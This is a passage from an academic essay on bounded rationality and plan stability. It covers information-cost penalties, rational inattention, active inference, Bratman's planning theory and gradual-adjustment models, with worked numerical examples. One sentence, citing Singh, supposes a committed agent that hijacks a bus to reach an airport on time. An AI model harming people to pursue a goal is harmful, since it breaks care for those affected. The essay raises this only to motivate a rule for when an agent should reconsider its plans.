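The first sum is the expected utility of the policy. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of P from Q, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is the average, weighted by the new probabilities, of the natural logarithm of the ratio between each act's new probability and its default probability. The divergence is zero if the agent keeps the default and positive otherwise. With two acts and an even default, it is 0.005 nats for a 55:45 policy, 0.37 nats for a 90:10 policy, and 0.69 nats (one bit) for a policy that always takes the same act. A nat is the unit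 of divergence when natural logarithms are used, and each nat lowers the agent's score by 1/β units of utility.

The solution takes only a few steps. At the best policy, the agent cannot gain by shifting a little probability from one act to another, so the derivative of the objective must be the same for every act:

U(x) − (1/β)(ln(P(x)/Q(x)) + 1) = a constant

Rearranging gives ln(P(x)/Q(x)) = βU(x) plus another constant. Since the probabilities must add up to 1,

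P(x) = Q(x)e^(βU(x)) / Z, where Z = Σ Q(y)e^(βU(y))

The agent therefore multiplies each default probability by e^(βU) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. As β falls towards 0, the penalty for leaving the default grows so large that the agent stays with it. The penalty vanishes as β grows without bound, and the agent becomes a maximiser. An act with a default probability of zero is never chosen, however good it is.

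The penalty makes the objective strictly concave, so there is exactly one best policy for each state of belief. Because the best policy is unique, Berge's theorem implies that it changes continuously as beliefs change.

### The two projects at different prices

If the default is to pick each project with probability 1/2, and β = 1, the formula reduces to P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−(20p − 10))). The agent then works on A with probability about 0.45 at p = 0.49 and about 0.55 at p = 0.51, whereas a maximiser's probability would go from 0 to 1. At p = 0.51, the smoother policy has an expected utility of 5.01, about 0.09 less than the maximiser's 5.1.

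| β | Probability of A at p = 0.49 | Probability of A at p = 0.51 | Expected loss at p = 0.51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| 100 | almost 0 | almost 1 | almost 0 |

At β = 1, the loss is greatest when p is about 0.44 or 0.56, where it reaches 0.28. When p is further from 0.5, the agent rarely chooses wrongly; at p = 0.9, it picks A more than 999 times in 1,000. In general, the agent never loses more than (1/β) ln(1/Q) in expected utility, where Q is the default probability of the best act. This limit is small if the default already favours that act, but if the default gives it one chance in a million, the loss can be as high as 13.8/β.

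The policy's rate of change is also bounded. If all utilities lie in a range of width M, a change in credences of total variation distance d changes the logarithm of the odds between any two acts by at most 2βMd. In the example this bound is 2 × 1 × 10 × 0.02 = 0.4, which equals the actual change. But the bound grows with the stakes. If each project paid 1,000 instead of 10, the agent with β = 1 would go from almost certainly choosing B at p = 0.49 to almost certainly choosing A at p = 0.51. In practice the agent's policy would jump again, even though it would still be a continuous function of its beliefs.

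An uneven default changes the value of p at which the agent is equally likely to pick either project. If the default gives A a probability of 0.9, the agent still picks A with probability 0.88 at p = 0.49, and the two projects become equally likely only when p falls to about 0.39.

The penalty makes sense only if it corresponds to something the agent really loses. At p = 0.51, choosing A for certain scores 5.1 − 0.69 = 4.41 on the new objective, the default scores 5, and the 55:45 policy scores 5.005. If one bit of decision-making really does use up 0.69 units of utility, the agent is right to leave its choice largely to chance. If it doesn't, the agent loses 0.09 units of expected utility by following the 55:45 policy instead of choosing A for certain.

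### Interrupted deliberation

To avoid the regress that troubles metareasoning, *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) explains the penalty by describing an agent that never considers it. The agent tries to maximise utility, runs out of resources at a moment it did not foresee, and has to act on whatever conclusion it has reached. To an outside observer, it looks as though the agent had been trading utility against the resources used in deliberation.

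The logarithm comes from a model of search. The agent draws candidates at random from its default until it hits a target. If each draw hits the target with probability r, the agent needs 1/r draws on average. Ortega and colleagues assume that the cost of reaching a target depends only on r, rises as r falls, and adds up when the agent narrows its search in stages. Narrowing the field to a hundredth must then cost as much as narrowing it to a tenth twice. Among continuous functions, only −(1/β) ln r has these properties.

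An agent can follow the resulting rule without calculating Z. It draws an act x from the default and accepts it with probability e^(β(U(x) − t)), where t is a target at least as high as the best act's expected utility. If it rejects x, it draws again. With β = 1, p = 0.51 and t = 5.1, it always accepts A and accepts B 82% of the time, which produces the 55:45 policy. This is a form of satisficing in which the threshold for a good enough act is partly random.

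The procedure is most attractive when there are too many options to examine. Ortega and colleagues simulated it with a million policies whose utilities ranged from 0 to 1. The number of policies the agent inspected grew roughly in proportion to β and would have been the same for a larger set with the same spread of utilities. In their set-up, β = 50 gives about 100 inspections on average and a utility of about 0.98.

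Interruption explains why an agent falls short of the maximum, but it does not by itself imply this particular penalty. An agent that examined its options in alphabetical order and was interrupted would also fall short, but in a quite different pattern. The logarithm depends on random search and on the assumptions about cost. The fact that the rule maximises something does not justify the penalty either, since Ortega and colleagues point out that for any policy, one can construct an objective that it maximises.

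In *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Lee (2014) derive the same policy from caution instead. They prove that the agent chooses as if playing against an imaginary adversary who can change each act's payoff after seeing the agent's policy, but who incurs an exponentially growing penalty for lowering payoffs. The adversary's best strategy is to make the agent indifferent between the acts. At β = 1 and p = 0.51, it lowers A's payoff by 0.095 and raises B's by 0.105, so that each is worth 5.005. On this reading, the agent randomises to protect itself, not because it is short of time. Both interpretations are consistent with the mathematics, so we cannot use it to determine whether the penalty represents effort.

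### Do bits measure effort?

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) gives a physical argument for the penalty. Every agent is a physical system, and putting a physical system into a chosen state takes work. Ortega and Braun imagine a single gas molecule in a box at temperature T. Confining it to a fraction r of the volume takes −kT ln r of work, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Halving the volume fixes one bit and takes about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature.

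That is far too little to matter to anyone choosing between projects. Ortega and Braun therefore let the work required per bit vary from one device to another. Turning a train to face north may fix no more information than moving the molecule, but it takes much more work. With this change the theory applies more widely, but the physical argument no longer determines how much work a real decision takes.

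Bits are also a poor guide to time. Suppose each draw in the search model takes a second. Finding a one-in-a-thousand act fixes about 10 bits and takes 17 minutes on average. Finding a one-in-a-million act fixes about 20 bits, which only doubles the penalty, but takes 11 and a half days on average.

The average number of draws also depends on the target. An agent that does not know the best expected utility in advance has to set its target high enough to be safe. At p = 0.51 and β = 1, a target of 5.1 requires 1.1 draws on average, and a target of 10 requires about 148. Both targets lead to the same policy, so the divergence is the same.

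The most awkward problem is that an agent can think hard without incurring a penalty. If it spends a week analysing its data and concludes that the projects are equally good, it keeps its even default and the divergence is zero. The penalty measures how far deliberation has moved the agent's policy, not how much the agent deliberated. Ortega and colleagues acknowledge that it is "not known" exactly how their information constraints relate to the time and memory that computer scientists measure.

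### What fixes β

Ortega and colleagues assume that all the limits on an agent's deliberation can be summarised by a single number, β. This number has meaning only relative to the scale of utility, since doubling every utility has the same effect on the policy as doubling β. Applying the theory therefore requires a way to find the right β for a given agent.

One suggestion is to derive the price from the agent's capacity. *Planning with Information-Processing Constraints and Model Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (Grau-Moya, Leibfried and colleagues, 2016) begins with an agent that can move at most K bits away from its default, then rewrites this limit as a price, a standard step in optimisation. For any single problem the two versions give the same policy. But an agent with a fixed limit faces a different price in each problem, and this undoes the smoothing.

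Suppose that the agent in the two-project example can move at most a tenth of a bit from its even default, which is enough to give one project a probability of 0.68. Expected utility rises linearly with the probability of picking the better project, so the agent always uses its whole allowance. It picks A with probability 0.68 whenever p is above 1/2 and with probability 0.32 whenever p is below, even if p differs from 1/2 by only one part in a million. With an allowance of a full bit, the probability of picking A jumps from 0 to 1 as p passes 1/2, as it does for any maximiser. The policy is smooth only if the price per bit stays the same as the options approach a tie, but under a capacity limit the implied price falls to zero.

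A limit seems a more natural description of an embedded agent than a price, because the agent has finite memory and time. A price makes sense if the agent can use what it saves on this decision for something else.

Economists usually estimate the price from people's choices. *Estimating a Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2026) treats it as the payoff that a person gives up for each unit of information. Economists can use such an estimate to predict what similar people will do in similar choices, but not to show that the people chose well, because a careless person would also appear to face a high price.

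### Rational inattention

That model belongs to a tradition that began with the economist Christopher Sims, who proposed that people attend to things only as much as is worthwhile. *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (Matějka and McKay, 2011) applies his theory to choices from a list, such as whom an employer hires after interviewing some candidates. The agent decides what to find out and how precisely, and the model subtracts λ from the agent's payoff for each unit of information. It measures information as mutual information, the average amount by which a signal reduces uncertainty about the payoffs. *Identification and Estimation of A Rational Inattention Discrete Choice Model* (2020) interprets mutual information as the number of yes-or-no questions the agent asks.

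If the true payoffs are v₁, v₂ and so on, the agent chooses option i with probability

P(i) = P₀(i)e^(vᵢ/λ) / Σ P₀(j)e^(vⱼ/λ)

This is Ortega and Braun's formula with 1/λ in place of β, except that the default P₀(i) follows from the agent's best plan for gathering information instead of being supplied separately. P₀(i) is the probability, before the agent has learned anything, that it will choose i. It may be zero for some options, which the agent then doesn't consider.

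In the two-project example, suppose each nat of information about s reduces the agent's utility by 10 units. At p = 0.51, becoming certain would raise its expected payoff by 4.9 but use up 6.9 units of utility. The agent does best with a weaker signal that leaves it 73% confident in one state or the other. Its expected payoff is then 7.3, or 6.2 after subtracting 1.1 for the information, compared with 5.1 if it acts at once. Before the signal arrives, the probability that it will work on A is 0.52. At p = 0.49 that probability is 0.48, so the agent's choice changes gradually with p. If p is below 0.27 or above 0.73, no signal gives a net gain, and the agent takes the project with the higher expected payoff.

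After receiving the signal, this agent is an ordinary maximiser. Its credence in s is now 0.73 or 0.27, and it puts everything into the project with the higher expected utility. Its choice looks random only to someone who cannot see the signal. If there were nothing more to learn about s, the agent would switch from B to A at p = 1/2, as before. Sims's theory thus explains why choices vary while keeping the claim that agents should maximise expected utility on their current beliefs. Ortega and Braun's agent, by contrast, can know that A is better and still pick B.

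The exponential form depends on Sims's measure of information. Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues (2020), in *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention*, show that other measures of the cost lead to other choice rules, and that for a given prior belief these include any rule in a large class that economists already used. The theory has better support as an account of how evidence accumulates. *Identification in discrete choice models with imperfect information* (2019) reports that some models of agents who gather evidence bit by bit predict the same choices as a model in which agents acquire information all at once, provided the cost takes a suitable form.

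### Duplicate options

An even default depends on how one lists the options. Suppose someone lists project A twice, as "A in the morning book" and "A in the evening book", although the work is the same. An even default then gives each entry a probability of 1/3. At p = 0.49 and β = 1, the agent works on A with probability 0.62, up from 0.45, although B is still the better project. Large numbers of mediocre options have a similar effect. If one act is worth 10 and a thousand others are worth 5, an agent with β = 1 and an even default chooses the best act only 13% of the time.

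Ortega and colleagues show that splitting an option doesn't change the agent's probability of choosing it if its default probability is split as well. With defaults of 1/4 for each version of A and 1/2 for B, the agent again chooses A with probability 0.45. But whoever sets the default must already know which entries are the same act. This is easy when two entries are names for one project, but harder when they are research plans that share most of their steps, because there is no obvious rule for how much of the default they should share.

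A rationally inattentive agent avoids the problem if it knows that two entries always have the same payoff. It gains nothing by telling them apart, so the duplicates share the probability that a single option would have had. Real agents may not know this. Engh (2025), in *Rational Inattention to States and Choice Characteristics*, considers agents for whom identifying the options takes effort, and finds that their choices lean towards the most common characteristics. Someone who grabs a can without reading the label is likely to get the brand that fills most of the shelf, so the number of copies ought to affect the prediction in that case.

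### Active inference

Active inference, a theory of perception and action that grew out of Karl Friston's work in neuroscience, represents goals as probabilities. An agent that wants to be warm has a preferred distribution over outcomes in which being warm is very probable, whereas a decision theorist would say that the agent gives being warm a high utility. The agent acts to make the outcomes it predicts match the ones it prefers.

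Da Costa, Tenka and colleagues (2024), in *Active Inference as a Model of Agency*, score each course of action by its expected free energy, which has two parts. Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the predicted outcomes from the preferred ones. Ambiguity is how uncertain the agent's observations would be even if it knew the state of the world, so an agent that keeps ambiguity low seeks out informative situations. They claim that the theory encompasses the principles of expected utility.

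Kuhn (2025), in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis*, tests that claim using Ortega and Braun's framework. He starts with an expected-utility agent and limits how far its distribution over outcomes may move from a prior one. The solution is the prior probability times e^(βU), rescaled to sum to 1. Kuhn treats this as the agent's preferred distribution and substitutes it back into the objective. The agent then maximises this objective by choosing the act whose predicted outcomes diverge least from the preferred ones. Active inference recommends the same act when the agent can observe the state of the world directly.

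When the agent sees only partial evidence of the state, the two objectives differ by one term, which gives the bounded utility agent an additional reason to keep its future observations varied. Even in the simpler case, the theories agree only if the agent's utility is a linear function of the reward. Economists often assume that it isn't, for example to explain why people avoid risk. The derivation also assumes that the preferred distribution is the same whatever the agent does. This is a substantial assumption, because Kuhn derives that distribution from a prior made up of predictions about what each act would bring, and these differ between acts.

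Kuhn also disputes an example in which active inference supposedly does better. An animal has two moves in a T-shaped maze. One arm holds a reward of 1 and the other a punishment of −1, and the animal cannot leave an arm after entering it. A cue at the foot of the maze reveals which arm holds the reward. An expected-utility agent that plans both moves will check the cue first, because checking has a utility of 1 and guessing has an expected utility of 0, although earlier authors had written that an expected-utility agent would be indifferent to the cue.

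None of this makes the switch between projects gradual. Suppose the preferred distribution gives a payoff of 10 a probability e¹⁰ times that of a payoff of 0. Projects A and B lead to the same two payoffs with the probabilities swapped, so their expected free energies differ by 20p − 10, the same as the difference in expected utility. Kuhn's agent takes the act with the lowest divergence, so it switches entirely from one project to the other at p = 1/2. Da Costa and colleagues convert expected free energy into a probability for each act, which would be 0.55 for A at p = 0.51, but their simulated agent then carries out the most probable act.

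### Smooth probabilities and steady conduct

In Ortega and colleagues' theory, the agent must draw its act at random from the policy, because always taking the most probable act would be a different policy and would use more information than the agent has. Random drawing keeps the probabilities smooth, but makes the agent's behaviour erratic if it draws again each day.

Suppose that p stays at 0.51 for 100 days and β = 1. The agent changes projects from one day to the next with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or about 0.5, so it will switch about 49 times without having learned anything. If each switch reduces its utility by 1, it loses about 49 units by switching and another 9 by spending time on the worse project. A maximiser would work on A throughout. Thompson sampling has the same defect because it also makes a new random choice each day.

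Raising β makes the agent change projects less often when it is away from the tie, only about 21 times at β = 10. But a higher β also makes its policy more sensitive to its beliefs, and if p stays at exactly 1/2, the agent changes projects every other day on average whatever β is. The original complaint was that small changes in belief produce large changes in action, but an agent that redraws its act near a tie makes large changes even when its beliefs stay the same.

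If effort is divisible, the agent can treat its probabilities as shares and move from 45% of its effort on A to 55%. In the two-project example this has the same expected utility as randomising, and the agent's behaviour changes smoothly. For acts that it cannot divide, the agent could draw a single number u between 0 and 1 at the outset and work on A whenever P(A) is above u. Before u is known, its probability of working on A is still 0.45 or 0.55, but when p rises from 0.49 to 0.51 only one agent in ten changes projects. An agent that does change still moves all its effort at once, because it has a sharp threshold like a maximiser's, though a randomly placed one.

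The agent can also build persistence into the default. Later proposals do this by using yesterday's policy as the default, but the default can also refer to the current project. If the default is to continue that project with probability 0.99, then at p = 0.51 and β = 1 the agent changes projects about once in 100 days. The penalty formula is unchanged, and nearly all the improvement comes from the default. The information penalty alone would not give an agent a tendency to continue what it was doing.

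## Keeping to plans and intentions

For an agent that has already decided what to do, the obvious default is to carry out the decision. The philosopher Michael Bratman thinks agents with limited time could hardly manage without such decisions. His planning theory, set out in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), treats an intention for the future as a state of mind distinct from beliefs and desires. A traveller who merely wants to fly home on Sunday may still be weighing whether to go. If she intends to fly home, she has settled that question and can start working out how to get to the airport.

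### Partial plans

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman gives two reasons for forming intentions about the future instead of deciding when the time comes. First, deliberation takes time, and people may have little of it when they need to act. Second, people need to coordinate with one another and with their own later selves. If the traveller intends to fly on Sunday, her husband can arrange to meet her, and she can promise to be at work on Monday.

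Her plan leaves most details open, because she cannot foresee them and many would not be worth settling yet. But her plans must be consistent, meaning that she could carry them all out together if her beliefs are true. She must also fill in each plan, in good time, with the steps she believes it needs, a requirement called means-end coherence.

Bratman illustrates both demands with his own flight to San Francisco. He has to decide how to get from his hotel to the airport, since otherwise his plan will lack a necessary step. He cannot take the afternoon limousine, because he also plans to meet an old friend that afternoon. His plans leave him a cab or a bus after the meeting, and he chooses between them by weighing speed and convenience against cost, much as a decision theorist would. A maximiser could use the same short list as long as the best act was on it, but Bratman uses it without checking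 whether it is.

### The filter and the override

Bratman and colleagues turned this theory into a design for a reasoning program. The program stores the agent's beliefs, its desires, a library of recipes for getting things done, and the plans it has adopted. It works as follows:

1. A means-end reasoner finds plans that still lack a step and proposes ways to supply it.
2. An opportunity analyser proposes further options when the agent notices a change in its surroundings.
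3. A compatibility filter checks each proposal against the agent's existing plans and removes those that conflict with them.
4. An override mechanism, running alongside the filter, checks each proposal for signs of an important problem or opportunity. If it finds one, the proposal goes forward despite the conflict, and the agent reopens the part of its plan that stands in the way.
5. The agent deliberates about the remaining options and adds its choice to its plans. It may still decide to keep the old plan.

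Their example is Rosie, a robot that takes a new picture tube along to mend a faulty computer display. On arrival, Rosie discovers that someone has turned the contrast down. Turning it up conflicts with the plan to replace the tube, but is so much cheaper that reconsidering the plan is worthwhile. In another version, Rosie stops to consider repairing the old tube and correctly concludes that this would be slightly better, but the improvement is too small to justify the time spent deliberating.

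In a third version, Rosie ignores a spare tube that is slightly better than the one it brought. Rosie would have chosen the spare if it had compared the two, but the comparison would have kept it from more important work. Bratman and colleagues see no fault in a design that leads to this result.

No override can avoid every mistake, because a more sensitive one catches more good opportunities but also wastes more time on deliberation. If tubes are expensive, Rosie should probably reconsider whenever there is an alternative to replacing one. If the available tubes are very similar, it should probably use the one it brought.

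The 1988 design does not specify what the override should look for. *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, by Cariani, points out that the override must take less computation than deliberation, or the agent might as well deliberate about everything. The override can therefore only roughly predict what deliberation would conclude. An early simulation let a new goal through if it was worth more points than the current goal by some fixed margin. That works when the agent can see the points, but estimating an option's overall value is usually most of the work of deliberating. Cariani proposes that an agent reconsider when a conflicting option looks good enough in some respect that the agent can assess with almost no computation.

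In the two-project example, suppose that an agent committed to A reconsiders only if B's expected utility is higher by more than 2. The agent will ignore a fall in p from 0.51 to 0.49 and reconsider only when p drops below 0.4. Under the same rule, an agent committed to B will reconsider only when p rises above 0.6. As with a switching cost, the choice still reverses sharply, but at a different value of p. If tracking p is hard work, the agent will need a cruder signal for when to reconsider, such as news that A's sponsor has withdrawn.

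### Leaving a question closed

Bratman's most distinctive claim is that it can be reasonable to act on an intention even if one would reasonably have abandoned it after reconsidering. He contrasts this with Donald Davidson's remark that an intention is "like an interim report", which has no authority once the agent's view of the situation changes.

Some changes in belief give an agent more reason to reconsider a plan than others. Someone on her way to the theatre must reconsider if she learns that the performance is cancelled, but need not if she hears that the play is even better than she thought. It is harder to tell whether she should reconsider if the tickets cost more than she expected, or if she discovers that a string quartet is playing nearby. Reconsidering would take time and might upset other plans that she has fitted around the play. It is worthwhile only if she would change her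 mind and gain more from the change than she lost by reconsidering.

A person can seldom work out case by case whether to reconsider a plan, since that would bring back the deliberation she was trying to avoid. Bratman says that people rely on habits instead, and that it is reasonable not to reconsider if the habit behind this can be expected to satisfy the person's desires well enough in the long run. Part of a habit's value comes from its effect on other people, who are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely cancels.

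Bratman adds a limit: an agent must reconsider her plan if it is obvious to her that changing it would be worth the trouble, unless she has some special reason to distrust her judgement. He includes this limit because of J. J. C. Smart's objection to rule utilitarianism, the view that people should follow the rules that have the best consequences. Smart thought it superstitious to obey such a rule when breaking it would clearly have better consequences, and Bratman does not want to recommend the same superstition about habits.

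### A half-built bridge

Suppose some villagers can build a footbridge at a northern or a southern crossing. They estimate that a bridge at either place would be worth 100 units of utility. Each would take ten weeks to build, and each week's work reduces their utility by 4. They start in the north. If they later move south, they must start over.

Now suppose a rumour about the southern crossing makes them unsure which bridge would be more valuable. Their best estimate of the difference is still zero, with a standard deviation of 10. A survey would reveal the actual difference but reduce their utility by 2. The survey's value depends on how much they have already built.

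| Weeks of work done in the north | Expected advantage of staying | Value of the survey | Is it worth 2? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4.0 | Yes |
| 1 | 4 | 2.3 | Just |
| 2 | 8 | 1.2 | No |
| 5 | 20 | 0.08 | No |

From the second week on, the villagers do better to ignore such rumours than to reconsider the site each time they hear one. They don't need the formula behind the table to do this, because a habit of sticking with the chosen site once work is well under way is enough. The habit may also bring a benefit not shown in the table, since a neighbouring village will be more willing to build a road to the northern crossing if it trusts them to finish.

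Suppose instead that after five weeks an engineer reports that the northern bank is crumbling, so a bridge there would be worth only 30. Finishing it would now yield 30 − 20 = 10, and starting again in the south would yield 100 − 40 = 60. The villagers already have the information they need. If they carry on because they once decided to, or because they have already put in five weeks' work, they are being stubborn and will end up 50 worse off than if they switched.

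Suppose a milder report lowers the value of the northern bridge to 75, so that finishing it would yield 55 and moving would yield 60. Before anyone does this sum, the villagers might reasonably stay where they are out of a habit of ignoring small setbacks. Once they have done it, staying no longer saves them any thought, and if nothing else depends on the site, Bratman's theory gives them no reason to forgo the extra 5. If their neighbours have half built a road to the northern crossing, the villagers can count the wasted road as a further loss from moving, but a maximiser who cared about the neighbours would do the same.

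The planning theory therefore justifies keeping to a plan without reconsidering it, but not keeping to it after reconsidering and finding a better option. If an agent pursuing A checks its credence, finds that p = 0.49, and sees that it would lose nothing by switching, the theory does not require it to give up the 0.2 it could gain.

### Can a decision create a reason?

In *Are Intentions Reasons?* (2001), the philosopher John Broome argues against one defence of keeping to a plan, that the decision itself is a reason to carry it out. Suppose you have no reason for or against some act, and you happen to decide on it. If intentions were reasons, you would now have a reason to do it and none against, so you ought to do it. Broome finds it implausible that merely deciding could have this effect. Villagers who foolishly decided to build on quicksand would likewise have gained a reason to build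 there. This is called the bootstrapping objection, because the agent seems to create a reason out of nothing. Bratman himself raised it in 1987.

Bratman argues that an intention affects which options an agent considers, rather than being weighed alongside her other reasons. Its authority comes from how well planning in general serves her desires. Acting on an intention is reasonable if it was reasonable to form it and has been reasonable not to reconsider it since. A decision to build on quicksand fails the first condition, so sticking to it does not make it more reasonable.

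Other philosophers think that intentions do give reasons. According to Brunero's *Intentions and the Bootstrapping Objection*, Mark Schroeder and Christine Korsgaard hold that intending an end gives one a reason to take the means to it. T. M. Scanlon and Ruth Chang allow this only when the agent has sufficient but not conclusive reason for each of several options. Brunero raises a new version of the bootstrapping objection against both views, whereas Piller (2013), in *The Bootstrapping Objection*, argues that every version fails.

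On Scanlon and Chang's position, an agent's earlier decision can settle which project to pursue when either would be acceptable. A maximiser accepts both projects only if they are exactly equal, and at p = 0.49 they are not. The position therefore applies to near-ties only if, as Weatherson holds, choosing a slightly worse option can be permissible.

Cases of temptation are better examples of sensible persistence. Bales and Handfield (2021) discuss the Cookie Monster, who has resolved not to eat cookies but whose present beliefs and desires favour eating them. It seems absurd that he should have to give in, since he made the resolution to help him resist this very temptation. Richard Holton suggests that a resolution is an intention plus a second intention not to be deflected from the first. *Reconsidering Resolutions* (2016) objects that temptation can undermine the second intention as easily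 as the first.

Bratman's exception for people who distrust their own judgement may help here, because the Cookie Monster has good reason to distrust his judgement near a plate of cookies. The exception could also apply to some near-ties. If an agent knows that small movements in its credence are mostly noise, it has a reason to doubt that B is better when p falls to 0.49. However, a maximiser that knew this would not have let its credence move so far.

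### Habits that have become harmful

David Gauthier defended persistence more ambitiously, arguing that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that it is in the agent's interests to have. To test this view, Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* imagines a case on a desert island. You try to enslave Parfit by threatening to blow you both up. You can read his dispositions, so he protects himself by becoming someone who ignores threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, you threaten to set off the bomb unless he gives you a coconut.

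Gauthier's original view implies that Parfit should refuse to give in to a threat, and die, because he had good reason to acquire the disposition to ignore threats. Gauthier later required that the agent still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition had made his life go better. Parfit replies with a version in which ignoring threats once saved his life and rescuers have just landed on the beach. The disposition has done him more good than harm overall, but it would be senseless to die by acting on it now.

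Gauthier could avoid this result by requiring that the disposition be useful at the time of the act. But he wanted to show that it is rational to keep promises that one could secretly break. Being trustworthy helps people get others to make agreements with them, but it may no longer help when the time comes to keep those agreements. Parfit concludes that it can be rational to acquire a disposition but irrational to act on it.

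Bratman can agree about the coconut, because the case for handing it over is obvious. Parfit's objection is more damaging to Edward McClennen's view that an agent should carry out a useful plan even when nothing remains to be gained from it. McClennen applies this view to Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, in which a billionaire pays you a million dollars if at midnight you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon. The toxin will make you ill, and you will know whether you have the money before you have to drink it. McClennen recommends forming the intention and drinking the toxin, but Bratman says that by the afternoon you have no reason to drink it. Bratman allows that the designer of a machine might still build in a policy like McClennen's, since she can judge it by its long-run results without having to justify each act to herself.

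A habit may also do harm that the agent does not notice. Parfit's distinction suggests that the habit can be sensible even though the act is a mistake, whereas Bratman calls the act reasonable too. In practice, the agent needs a way to notice such cases without constantly checking for them. Singh (1991) observes in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality* that an intention is redundant if the agent reassesses the intention's expected utility at every moment. If the agent never reassesses it, a commitment to reaching the airport on time might lead the agent to hijack a bus. He proposes that the agent decide at the outset how much effort the goal is worth, and reconsider only after well exceeding that amount or running out of safe, low-effort methods. This rule would lead the agent to reconsider building a bridge that was taking far too much work, but not necessarily one that nobody needed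 any more.

### Ends that take time

Tenenbaum (2023), in *Precis of rational powers in action*, raises a different objection to moment-by-moment maximisation, one that applies even if the agent has unlimited time to think. Most of our ends take time to achieve and have no exact standard of success. Someone writing a book, for example, may not have settled exactly how good it must be or when it must be finished. He argues that a theory of choices at single moments cannot explain how to pursue such ends.

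Tenenbaum's example is someone who stops to listen to the radio while baking a cake. Another millisecond of listening will make no difference to the cake, so at each moment she prefers to keep listening. If she always acts on that preference, she will never finish baking. Tenenbaum denies that there is an exact moment at which she ought to stop, because her goal leaves open how tasty the cake must be and how late it can be ready. He concludes that she is permitted to return to the cake even while she would prefer to keep listening, and that she must do so at some point, though not at any particular moment. She can therefore act rationally at every moment and still be irrational over the afternoon as a whole.

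A maximiser will reply that each delay slightly increases the risk of a bad cake, and that the best time to stop is when this risk begins to outweigh the pleasure of listening. Tenenbaum answers with Warren Quinn's puzzle of the self-torturer, who wears a device that gives her electric shocks and receives $100,000 each time she permanently turns it up by one setting. She can hardly tell one setting from the next, but at the highest settings she would gladly return all the money to end the pain. According to decision theory, there must be a last setting at which she may stop, beyond which another $100,000 is not worth the extra pain.

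Tenenbaum thinks this implies something absurd about a person who already has equally severe back pain. If a company offered her $100,000 to test a cosmetic that would make the pain imperceptibly worse, she would have to refuse. A defender of maximisation can point out that another $100,000 may be worth less to the self-torturer, who is already rich by that stage, than to the person with back pain. The defender must still accept that, for anyone whose utilities cover every setting, some imperceptible increase in pain outweighs the money. Tenenbaum rejects the assumption that a rational agent needs such utilities, because he thinks a theory of how to pursue ends should allow ends that leave some comparisons open.

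Tenenbaum's theory can explain what is wrong with switching too often without faulting any single switch. Suppose a novelist with two books in progress works each week on whichever looks slightly more promising. Every week's choice could be acceptable, yet after ten years she might have finished neither. Bratman would tell her to settle on one. Tenenbaum considers separate intentions for the future unnecessary, because someone who is writing a book must already do what is needed to finish it and avoid whatever would prevent that.

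That requirement doesn't specify when she should stop switching. Tenenbaum leaves that to practical judgement. People whose judgement is imperfect can adopt more specific policies, such as writing 2,000 words a week, although too strict a policy would keep them indoors on a beautiful day in March. The novelist could meet her weekly quota and still alternate between the two books, so she would also need a policy about changing books, such as finishing a chapter before she switches.

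## Limiting how fast behaviour may change

A rule about finishing chapters would limit how often the novelist changes books. Limiting how much an agent's behaviour can change at one time is another way to make it steadier. In models that do this, the agent's next act depends on its last act as well as on its current beliefs and desires.

### Moving only when it is worthwhile

Attouch and Soubeyran (2009), in *"Worthwhile-to-move" behaviors as temporary satisficing without too many sacrificing processes*, describe an agent that explores the options close to what it is already doing. It moves only if the gain covers at least some fraction of the cost of moving, which can include effort, learning and the discomfort of giving up a habit. In the simplest version, the agent moves from act x to act y only if

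g(y) − g(x) ≥ θ × d(x, y)

Here g is utility, d(x, y) measures how different the two acts are, and θ is the smallest gain the agent will accept per unit of distance.

If utility has an upper limit, such an agent must settle down. Each unit of distance it travels raises its utility by at least θ, so the total distance cannot exceed the largest possible gain divided by θ. If its utility can rise by at most 5 and θ is 1, it can travel at most 5 units, however many moves it makes. Its steps therefore shrink towards zero, and under mild conditions it ends in what Attouch and Soubeyran call a permanent routine.

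The routine need not be the best one available. Suppose that θ is 1 and that g(x) = 10x − 5x² for x between 0 and 1, so that g is highest at x = 1. An agent at 0.9 stays there, because moving to 1 would gain only 0.05 and the rule requires 0.1. The loss here is small, but Attouch and Soubeyran warn that a routine can be worse than every local maximum (an act at least as good as all those near it).

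Attouch and Soubeyran use the model to revise Friedman's proposal that economists treat people as if they maximised utility. They propose that people behave as if they followed a "local search and proximal algorithm". At each step, the agent takes the act y within its search radius that maximises g(y) − θc(x, y), where x is its current act and c(x, y) is the cost of moving from x to y. Mathematicians had long used proximal algorithms, which penalise distance from the previous step, to make difficult optimisation problems easier to handle. Attouch and Soubeyran reinterpret the penalty as a cost of change.

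Their proofs assume that g stays the same. An ordinary maximiser would also converge if its beliefs and desires never changed, so convergence alone does not answer the instability argument. The argument is about how the agent responds when its credences change, and that response depends on the form of the cost.

### Shifting effort gradually

Suppose the agent in the two-project example can divide its effort, and let x be the share that goes to A. Expected utility is 10(1 − p) + (20p − 10)x, as before. The agent now maximises this minus (λ/2)(x − x₀)², where x₀ is the share that A received last period. Setting the derivative to zero gives

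x = x₀ + (20p − 10)/λ

or the nearest possible share if the result is below 0 or above 1. With λ = 2 and p = 0.51, the agent shifts 0.2/2 = 0.1 of its effort to A each period, so a full switch from B takes ten periods. At p = 0.9 the formula calls for a shift of 4, far more than the agent's whole effort, so it switches at once. A change of 0.02 in its credence never changes its next act by more than 0.2.

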